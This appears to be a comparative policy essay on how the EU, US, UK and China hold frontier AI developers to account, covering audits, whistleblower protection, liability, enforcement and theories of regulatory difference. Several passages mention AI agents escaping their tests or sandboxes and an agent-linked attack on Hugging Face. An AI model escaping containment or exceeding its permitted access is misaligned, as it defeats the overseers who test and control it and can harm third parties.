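In the EU, signatories of the Code's safety chapter normally use outside evaluators of their choice, but they don't have to if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The AI Office can also appoint its own experts to evaluate a model. This removes the auditor's financial interest in pleasing the developer, but the office is short of the staff and expertise it requires. Chinese companies may run the tests for their CAC filing themselves or hire someone else, and officials then review the results. British law requires no audit of a frontier model, and AISI can test one only with the developer's consent.

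### Whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people outside management who know that a company has kept an incident quiet. SB 53 protects any employee who reports a breach of the act, including a failure to report an incident. It protects warnings about a catastrophic danger that breaks no law only when they come from employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this group has unclear boundaries and excludes contractors, even though companies often use them to test their models.

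Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee who made the report each month and inform the board each quarter. The state fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is 0.002 percent of revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. The Institute expects private lawsuits to be a stronger deterrent because a successful whistleblower could win damages. But Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes the remedies as ambiguous and predicts long, expensive litigation.

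The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers contractors and relatives who might suffer retaliation, and since 2 August 2026 it has expressly applied to breaches of the AI Act. It may not help an engineer in San Francisco whose contract is governed by California law. British law protects workers who disclose a danger to health or safety and does not cap compensation. Workers face the fewest conditions when they tell their employer, more when they tell a listed regulator, and the most when they go to the press. But no listed regulator supervises frontier models in general. A proposed US federal law would cover former employees and independent contractors, according to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. China's Interim Measures allow users to report a service to the authorities but do not protect a developer's staff.

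### Who pays the victim

Fines go to the state, so people who want compensation usually have to sue, and whether they win can depend on whether the law treats software as a product.

From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make companies liable for injuries caused by defective software, even if no one was careless. If an app's faulty insulin recommendation puts a diabetic patient in hospital, she must prove that the app was defective and that the defect injured her. Since the company will hold the evidence, a court can order it to disclose that evidence once she has made a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) adds that a company remains liable when a hacker exploits a weakness in its product, and when the defect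 results from a missing safety update.

The directive leaves large gaps in the cases discussed so far. Only natural persons can claim under it, so it would not compensate Hugging Face. It covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. Discrimination and purely financial loss do not by themselves create a claim, so the directive does not help the borrower whose lender counted a repaid debt.

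It also applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December. The 1985 directive will continue to govern older products for about ten years (Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026)). Member states must write the new rules into national law, and some are late. Spain was still at an early stage in late October. Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, although the responsible department said it would meet the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Private parties generally can't bring claims against each other directly under an EU directive, so a patient in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

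The Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. This could have helped people harmed by discriminatory software. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

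The summer's incidents revived the idea of AI liability rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a socialist member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal had left and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies behind one system. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that by 26 October those allies disagreed about bringing the rules back. A Green member said of an exploding phone charger that "we never call it innovative". The comparison works for an app that injures someone, but the Product Liability Directive already covers that case, so the argument for a second directive rests on the harms the first one leaves out.

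Italy has already adopted its own liability rules. Its Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September, gives people harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the liability insurer, as Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* explains. If other EU countries adopt different rules, developers will face the patchwork of national laws that the EU's common market is supposed to prevent.

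In the US, people injured by AI mostly sue under state tort law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability and other claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. The company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. The sums can be much larger when many people sue together. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion for downloading pirated books. Hugging Face might have a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law. But the people at OpenAI apparently did not mean to attack anyone, and the Institute for Law & AI writes that courts would first have to settle hard questions about intent.

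British product liability law dates from 1987, and lawyers doubt that it covers downloaded software. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed including software and AI. Its consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and its final report should follow late that year. Unless the law changes, a claimant may have to prove negligence, meaning that the company owed her a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and caused her loss. Reasonable care is hard to establish when developers do not fully understand their own technology.

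Chinese courts have moved in the opposite direction from Brussels. The Hangzhou Internet Court heard a case in which a chatbot gave a user false information about a university and promised him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. In a ruling publicised in January 2026, the judges held that the promise did not bind the company and that generative AI was a service, not a product. The user therefore had to prove fault, and he failed. Developers do sometimes lose, as in 2024, when the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered the operator of an AI service to pay 10,000 yuan for generating images that copied the Japanese character Ultraman.

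### What enforcement has produced

**China** has acted against the largest number of services. In June 2025 the CAC announced that the first stage of a campaign against the abuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 apps, mini-programs and agents. In April 2026 it had local officials sanction the video editor Jianying, the companion app Maoxiang and the image generator Jimeng AI for failing to label AI-generated content properly. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes the penalties as warnings and orders to correct the problem. All three belong to ByteDance, so the regulator does penalise large companies, but warnings are mild for a company of that size. The campaign total also combines several kinds of violation and provides little information about frontier safety.

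A Chinese citizen has few ways to make the CAC answer for its decisions. She can ask for an administrative review or sue, but the courts work under Party leadership, and voters cannot remove the government. Supporters of the system would say that officials answer to superiors who can end their careers, and that removing a harmful app within days protects many people who would never sue. This is an advantage when the leadership wants the harm stopped, but it does little for someone who complains that the regulator wrongly removed an app or ignored a harm the leadership would rather not discuss.

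**The United States** has a few federal cases and a longer list of state and private ones. In December 2023, the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. It also made DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", pay $193,000. In December 2025, under a new administration, it cancelled an earlier order against the AI writing service Rytr, so a company's accountability to the FTC can depend on which administration is in office. Massachusetts obtained $2.5 million in July 2025 from the student lender Earnest, which it accused of using AI models that disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants.

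US federal law imposes no general duty on frontier developers to prevent harm before it happens, which is the obvious objection to the American approach. Supporters of litigation answer that a company fearing a billion-dollar judgment will take precautions without being told which ones. Lawsuits can also force the company to hand over internal documents, and a jury does not depend on the administration's goodwill. Litigation works best when claimants can trace the harm to a company and the company can afford to pay for it. A developer that would go bankrupt after losing $50 billion has no more financial reason to prevent a $500 billion disaster than a $50 billion one.

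**The European Union** had not fined any provider of a general-purpose model under the AI Act by early December 2026. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Authorities have used other laws against AI services. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and the company contested the fine in court. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act after its Grok tool produced sexualised images of people, as Help Net Security noted.

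A careful investigation usually takes longer than four months, and the Commission could not impose fines until August, so the lack of a fine after four months is not evidence of failure. Advance duties can also work without penalties. OpenAI has filed incident reports in Brussels, whereas SB 53 probably did not oblige it to report the Hugging Face attack in California. This defence will weaken if the Commission finds a serious breach and still imposes nothing. According to Bloomberg, formal proceedings could increase tensions with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

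**The United Kingdom** has penalised uses of AI under laws written for other purposes. The ICO fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine the following year, but in October 2025 a higher tribunal restored the ICO's case and sent it back for another hearing. In November 2025, Ofcom fined the operator of a site that makes fake nude images £50,000 for lacking proper age checks. It opened its own investigation of X over Grok in January 2026. None of these cases concerned the safety of a frontier model.

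For frontier safety, the UK relies on ministers answering to Parliament. Supporters can point out that this is faster than a lawsuit and that MPs can remove a government that handles the risk badly. Developers and AISI gave public answers within weeks at the autumn's hearings. But if MPs question a minister about a dangerous release, the minister can truthfully reply that no law allowed the government to stop it. By convention, the government has two months to respond to a select committee's report, so it has until 18 January 2027 to reply to the business committee about the ten gaps.

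## Why the four differ: rival explanations and how they fare

When a frontier model causes harm, ministers answer to MPs in Britain, while companies answer to courts in the United States, the AI Office in the EU and the CAC in China. There are at least five explanations for such differences. None was designed for frontier AI, and researchers developed most of them for other technologies, such as social media, pesticides and genetically modified crops.

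### Regulatory philosophy

The best-known explanation is that governments hold different beliefs about what digital technology is for. *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire* (Bradford, 2023), an essay drawn from the book *Digital Empires*, describes three models. The American model is market-driven and built on free speech, incentives to innovate and distrust of government. China's is state-driven and aims at technological dominance, social harmony and control over what citizens communicate. The EU's is rights-driven, because Europeans expect regulation to protect fundamental rights and democracy and to spread the benefits of technology fairly. Americans often argue that governments do not understand technology, but Europeans worry more that technology companies have a poor grasp of constitutional democracy. The UK is not one of Bradford's three "digital empires".

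On this account, we would expect the US to be reluctant to bind AI developers, the EU to legislate for rights and China to control content. All three have broadly done so. Bradford also thought the American model was losing support even in the US, which would then have to join forces with the EU or accept China's growing influence. Since January 2025 the US federal government has tried to avoid both.

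Huq (2025), in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, objects that Bradford's theory is hard to disprove, because she can reply that any policy that does not fit is an exception to a central tendency. He therefore looks at what governments do rather than what they say. American military spending helped to create Silicon Valley, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $39 billion in incentives for chip manufacturing. European integration began with economic treaties in the 1950s that did not mention individual rights. Five years after the GDPR took effect, national authorities had not decided about 85 percent of complaints, according to the privacy group NOYB. Huq concludes that the transatlantic contrast is exaggerated and that interests explain more than ideas.

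He finds the state-driven model the most persuasive of the three, but only if it is defined by China's methods. Almost every government wants economic growth, but few use digital tools for political control as often as China does.

Huq's evidence on subsidies weakens Bradford's theory less than he suggests, because a government can pay for chip factories and still decline to regulate what companies do with the chips. The American order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 is a more serious problem for the theory, because a government with a strong faith in markets would be unlikely to do that to one of its leading companies.

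### Political culture

Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard studies how societies decide which expert claims to trust. *Civic Epistemologies* defines a society's civic epistemology as the culturally specific ways in which its public expects the state's expertise to be produced, tested and used in decisions.

Jasanoff (2005), in *In the democracies of DNA*, compared how Britain, Germany and the US regulated abortion, assisted reproduction, stem cells and genetically modified crops. Americans mostly let companies and clinics experiment, and took complaints to court afterwards. The British let experts settle hard cases within a framework set by Parliament. Germans preferred strict laws that left little room for discretion. Britain allowed research on embryos up to about 14 days after fertilisation, under a specialist authority. Germany banned the creation or destruction of embryos for research, but let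 scientists import stem cells that existed abroad before a cut-off date.

AI policy closely resembles the pattern Jasanoff described, but her comparison explains it only in part. Britain again has an expert body, the US again has lawsuits, and the EU's AI Act uses clear categories, somewhat as Germany did. But the EU is not Germany, and Jasanoff did not study China. Britain's embryo authority also differs from AISI because it works under a 1990 statute and can refuse a clinic a licence, so trust in experts does not explain why AISI has no legal powers.

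The political scientist Robert Kagan offers a cultural explanation of the American preference for courts. He calls it adversarial legalism. *The Same Only Different* quotes him defining the term as policymaking, implementation and dispute resolution through "party-and-lawyer-dominated legal contestation". Kagan found that studies of rich democracies repeatedly concluded that Americans carry out policy in a more adversarial and legalistic way than others do. He also asked whether lawyers cause this or merely do what their clients want.

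Kagan's theory implies that Americans will litigate over AI whichever party governs. xAI's challenge to Colorado's law and the federal task force whose only job is to sue states over their AI laws both fit the theory well. But xAI and the federal government each wanted to litigate, which suggests that lawyers are not the only cause of the litigation.

### Precaution

A third explanation is that governments differ in how much proof of danger they need before they act. David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, summarises his book *The Politics of Precaution* in a 2012 article of the same name in The Regulatory Review. He argues that American health, safety and environmental rules were generally stricter than European ones from 1960 to 1990, and that European rules were generally stricter afterwards. His examples from the later period include rules on hormones in beef, genetically modified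 crops and chemicals.

Vogel gives three reasons why Europe and the US diverged. After about 1990, Europeans became alarmed about risks more often than Americans did. Support for regulation in the US split along party lines, while European politicians on the right often continued to back it. American officials had to justify new rules with rigorous risk assessments, while Europeans adopted the precautionary principle, which lets regulators restrict a technology while its dangers are still uncertain. He adds that when the federal government was deadlocked, states such as California often copied European rules.

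Jonathan Wiener and his co-authors dispute that the change happened. Vogel had chosen prominent cases, which may not be typical. For their book *The Reality of Precaution*, they compiled a list of risks from the research literature (2,878, according to Wiener (2014)), drew 100 at random and scored how strictly each side regulated them in every year from 1970 to 2004.

Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) report in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* that Europe and the US were equally precautionary throughout for about a third of the risks. For about another fifth, one side was stricter over the whole period, with the cases split almost evenly between Europe and the US. Where relative strictness changed, it moved towards Europe only slightly more often than towards the US. The two sides changed places on only 5 percent of the risks. The researchers' separate case studies found that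 Europe had become more cautious about genetically modified food, toxic chemicals and climate change, and the US about mad cow disease, fine particles in the air, tobacco and terrorism.

They also found a problem with the timing of Vogel's third cause. American presidents had required cost-benefit analysis at least ten years before 1990, so the requirement cannot easily explain a change that began around then. The EU began adopting similar assessments in 2001, when Vogel's account implies it should have been moving the other way.

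Wiener and colleagues have much the better evidence on whether Europe is more cautious in general, because a random sample is the right way to answer that question. It is less useful for predicting how governments will treat one highly visible technology, and their data stop long before modern AI. Their explanation, which attributes differences in caution to the particular crisis, institutions and people involved in each risk, may be more useful than the average. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, had already considered five sets of explanations, including political systems, legal systems and trade protectionism, and found none that fully accounted for the pattern.

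### Constitutional structure

Governments also differ in what their constitutions let them do. The EU may legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and one of its broadest powers is to harmonise national rules for the single market. A law on AI products was therefore much easier to justify than a general law on AI and society. Member states remain responsible for national security, which helps explain why no EU body tests models as the American NSA does.

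Bargaining between institutions also shaped the Act. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) reports that the Act began as a product safety law and that the European Parliament had fundamental rights added despite pressure from the Commission. It also reports that the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold was a compromise between opposing camps in the Parliament and the Commission that wanted 10²⁴ and 10²⁶. With a different balance of votes, the same European culture could have produced a less "rights-driven" law.

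The American constitution makes federal statutes hard to pass but lets a president easily revoke a predecessor's order. It also leaves the states free to legislate until Congress displaces their laws, and the First Amendment gives companies grounds to challenge rules on model output. We should therefore expect federal policy to change with the president while states and courts fill the gaps.

British ministers with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass the laws they want. The constitution therefore explains how quickly they can change policy, but not why the UK has no AI Act. In China, no opposition party or independent court can block a rule that the leadership wants, and the CAC is also the office of a Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. On this account, the CAC's rules should come quickly and follow the leadership's priorities.

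### Material interest

The last explanation is that governments protect their own interests. Most frontier developers are American, and their most serious challengers are Chinese. The EU has Mistral but imports most of its frontier models. Britain is home to Google DeepMind, but an American company owns it. According to legal commentary published by Mondaq (2026), British AI also relies on American cloud services, imported computing power and foreign capital. The commentary warns that commercial realities may constrain enforcement by a government in this position.

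A government that hosts developers would therefore resist rules that burden them, and one that imports models would be readier to regulate. *Achieving a 'Good AI Society'* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021) describes the EU's aim of "digital sovereignty" as a response to American and Chinese companies that dominate parts of its economy. But fear of falling behind would make an importer less willing to regulate. According to Chun and colleagues, President Macron lobbied during the AI Act negotiations for exemptions that would help open-source developers such as Mistral.

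Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that the US would resist "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" over AI. One would expect this position from the country with the most developers to protect, but the US might have taken it even if it had fewer.

California is a difficult case for this theory because it is home to several of the leading developers, yet it was the first state to pass a law on frontier models. Industry interests may still have influenced how strict the law was. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 after strong industry opposition, and signed the milder SB 53 a year later.

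Companies also disagree about where their interests lie. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modelled on the one that polices Wall Street brokers. According to Observer (2026), the improvised suspension of Anthropic's models had convinced him that the US government needed a permanent system. A developer may prefer demanding rules to unpredictable ones. Saying that a government followed its interests therefore explains little unless we also know whose interests it followed and how those people understood them.

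### Testing the explanations against changes of course

Changes within one country test the rival explanations better than a comparison of the four governments at one moment. That comparison cannot show which explanation is right, because the four differ in culture, constitution and interests all at once. A national culture barely changes in two years, so it cannot by itself explain a policy change over that period.

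| Explanation | What it predicts | Changes that fit | Changes that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory philosophy | Each government keeps its main priority | The US drops Biden's duties in January 2025 | The EU delays protections for rights; the US suspends Anthropic's models |
| Political culture | Priorities and tools both change slowly | All four mostly keep their usual tools | Priorities change within days in the US and the UK |
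| Precaution, according to Vogel | Europe is more cautious; US policy divides by party; states copy Europe | The US reversal; Colorado's 2024 law | The EU's delays; Colorado's repeal |
| Precaution, according to Wiener and colleagues | Caution depends on the risk and on recent crises | The EU delays high-risk duties but keeps frontier duties; safety rises everywhere after the 2026 incidents | The US reversal, which followed an election |
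| Constitutional structure | Policy changes most easily where one person or party can change it | A new president revokes an order on his first day | Britain has no AI Act, although a majority could pass one |
| Material interest | Hosts protect developers; governments afraid of falling behind loosen rules | The EU's delays; the UK's turn to security | California's law; China's warnings about loss of control |

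**The United States, January 2025.** Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. The president had changed, but American culture, the constitution and the location of the developers had not. Fear of China was already widespread, but a new shock cannot be the cause, because the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model that same day and American technology shares did not fall sharply over it until a week later. Vogel's point about party division best explains why the two presidents wanted different things. The constitution explains why the reversal was so easy, since Biden had used an order that his successor could cancel with a signature.

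**The United Kingdom, 2025 and 2026.** The same Labour government was in office before and after AISI dropped "safety" from its name, so a change of party cannot explain the new name. Interest is a more likely cause, because the change came days after Britain joined the US in refusing to sign the Paris statement. But the evidence is circumstantial, and ministers insisted that the institute's work would stay the same.

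Britain's move towards possible legislation in late 2026 is harder to attribute to interest, since the country still depended on American models and Trump still opposed guardrails. Jasanoff describes a partial precedent. In 1996 the British public learned that official advisers had wrongly predicted that mad cow disease would not spread to people and had concealed their doubts. The government responded with a broader advisory commission and a national debate on genetically modified crops, and later approved one crop and refused two. In 2026 the experts at AISI gave the warning themselves, before any comparable disaster had happened. In both cases ministers changed course after the limits of expert knowledge became public, which fits Jasanoff's account of a country that governs technology through trusted specialists. But Burnham has so far promised an international agreement and no British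 statute, which a government worried about its dependence on American models might also do.

In 2026 the European Union delayed its rules on biased recruitment software while enforcing those on frontier models, which a government driven by rights should not have done. Missing standards and worry about competitiveness each explain part of the delay. The case also fits badly with Vogel's theory, under which Europe should be the more cautious side. Wiener and colleagues do better, because they expect caution to vary from risk to risk.

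Roberts and colleagues criticised the EU in 2021 for concentrating on the harm particular systems could do to individuals and neglecting wider disruption. Five years later, the duties on wider risks apply, but many of the protections for individuals have yet to take effect. The EU's philosophy was evidently compatible with almost the opposite emphasis.

In China, each version of TC260's framework from 2024 to 2026 has treated loss of control more seriously than the last. This is consistent with Bradford's state-driven model, because a state that values control has reason to fear AI it cannot control. But a framework that discussed only forbidden speech would have been equally consistent with the model, so the fit provides little support for it. A simple self-interest theory predicts that a country trying to catch up would play down such dangers. China has not done so, although it has kept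 most of the advice voluntary and continues to promote AI in every industry.

Frontier safety rose on the agenda in the UK, the EU, the US and China in the same few months of 2026, after the same incidents. Lasting national differences cannot explain why the four governments moved together. Crises and borrowing can both explain it, and Wiener and colleagues consider borrowing more typical of modern regulation than separate national blocs. Colorado borrowed the structure of the EU's AI Act, the British human rights committee proposed something similar, and TC260 cited industry reports of models that broke out of their tests.

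These four histories are thin evidence because they cover about two years, several possible causes often changed together, and we do not know what ministers said to one another in private. They rule out culture as the whole cause of a government's priorities, but we cannot use them to measure how much each of the other causes contributed.

### Why tools change less than priorities

Culture and constitution better explain how governments act than what they most want to achieve. When the EU reconsidered its AI statute, it passed another statute. Biden and Trump disagreed about almost everything in AI policy, but both relied on executive orders. British ministers renamed AISI but still left the regulation of banks to the FCA and of personal data to the ICO. China added agents and loss of control to its concerns, but the CAC kept using filings, orders and technical standards.

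The American case only partly fits Kagan's theory. The theory predicts lawsuits, and there have been plenty, but the federal government's most forceful action against a frontier developer was an export control. Observer describes the American system as a set of fast executive tools that an agency can use without new law. This looks less like adversarial legalism than like a president using powers Congress has already given him. But a customer of Anthropic then went to court over the order, as Kagan would expect.

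Inertia is another possible explanation for the stability. The CAC already had staff, forms and legal powers for filings when chatbots arrived, so it would probably have used them whatever Chinese people thought about authority. Two years is also too short to show that a habit is permanent. By Vogel's account, American regulators led for three decades before they lost their lead.

The effects of culture and constitution are hard to separate because both usually stay the same. Brexit is a rare exception. New EU laws generally stopped applying in Britain when the transition period expired at the end of 2020, but the country's political culture presumably stayed much the same. Had Britain remained a member, the AI Act would now bind its employers and banks, as the GDPR did before. Outside the EU, it kept its sector regulators, passed no AI statute and loosened its rules on automated decisions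 in February 2026. Britain could therefore have had either system with the same culture. This is good evidence that constitutional arrangements matter independently of culture, but it is imperfect because attitudes to European regulation were among the reasons people voted to leave.

In a smaller test in the other direction, Colorado adopted a European kind of law in 2024, so American culture did not make such a law impossible. But xAI challenged the law in court, the Justice Department joined the challenge, and the legislature replaced the law before it took effect. The American legal system made the law much easier to attack than it would have been in Europe, where a company cannot invoke the First Amendment.

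### What the public wants

Public opinion alone does not explain the differences, because in polls the countries most worried about AI are not those with the strictest rules. In a survey published by the communications firm Edelman in November 2025, 87 percent of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, against 39 percent in Germany, 36 percent in the UK and 32 percent in the US. Yet China has the strictest checks before a chatbot can launch, while the UK and the US, whose publics are at least as wary as Germany's, have far less AI legislation.

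Public demand for AI regulation is high almost everywhere. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. It found that 70 percent thought regulation was necessary and 46 percent were willing to trust AI systems.

In a Gallup poll in spring 2025, 80 percent of Americans wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, but federal policy was moving the other way. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in March 2025 that 88 percent thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. Twenty-one months later, no British regulator has a power of this kind designed for frontier models.

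The Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively (*How People Around the World View AI*, 2025). A median of 53 percent trusted the EU, 37 percent the US and 27 percent China, which was not among the countries polled. Among Americans, 44 percent trusted their own government to do it and 47 percent did not. People can therefore want regulation but distrust those who would write it, which weakens the pressure on politicians to act.

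Some of the gap between opinion and policy arises because people readily tell pollsters that AI needs rules, but few vote on the subject. Vogel's first cause concerned the intensity of public alarm as well as its extent. Opinion as strong as that in the exit poll from the American midterms is more likely to move Congress, although some of the voters who called AI and data centres important may have been thinking only of data centres. The international polls all predate the incidents of 2026, so they may understate current demand for safety rules.

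Policy can also shape opinion. Chinese respondents may trust AI partly because the state supervises it, state media praise it, or they have seen it improve their lives. Some may also be cautious about criticising a national priority to a stranger. A high trust score in China is therefore weak evidence that citizens approve of the CAC's rules in particular.

### The trouble with national character

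Critics of cultural explanations object that they easily turn into stereotypes, such as the American gambler, the timid European and the obedient Chinese citizen, which any new policy then seems to confirm. Wiener and colleagues warn that people readily accept catchy generalisations that match what they already believe. Their study and Vogel's book disagree about the facts, but both reject the idea that a nation has a fixed attitude to risk.

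Jasanoff is less open to this charge than many writers, because she defines political culture as the "systematic means by which a political community makes binding collective choices". A researcher can observe courts, expert committees and habits of public argument. But some of her evidence depends on interpretation. When a British widow won the right to use her dead husband's sperm, Jasanoff read one headline as a typically British family drama and another, in an international paper with an American flavour, as a typically American story of individual rights. Another reader could take both headlines as plain descriptions of a court case.

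The danger is greatest in writing on China, because many Western readers know little about how its rules are made and imagine that a single leader dictates them. Chun and colleagues describe a process that involves mid-level officials, academics, companies, start-ups and think tanks, with provinces competing for investment. In 2023 the CAC retreated from its demand that all AI output be true, and scholars have written three competing model laws. Both facts fit this description better than they fit dictation by a leader. China is still not pluralist in the way a democracy is, since the Party sets the limits of the debate and can end it.

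The idea that the Chinese have an ancient respect for authority explains particularly little. Mainland China makes chatbots pass a test on core socialist values, but Taiwan, which shares much of its language and heritage, does not. The Party's monopoly of power, which is less than 80 years old, explains that test much better.
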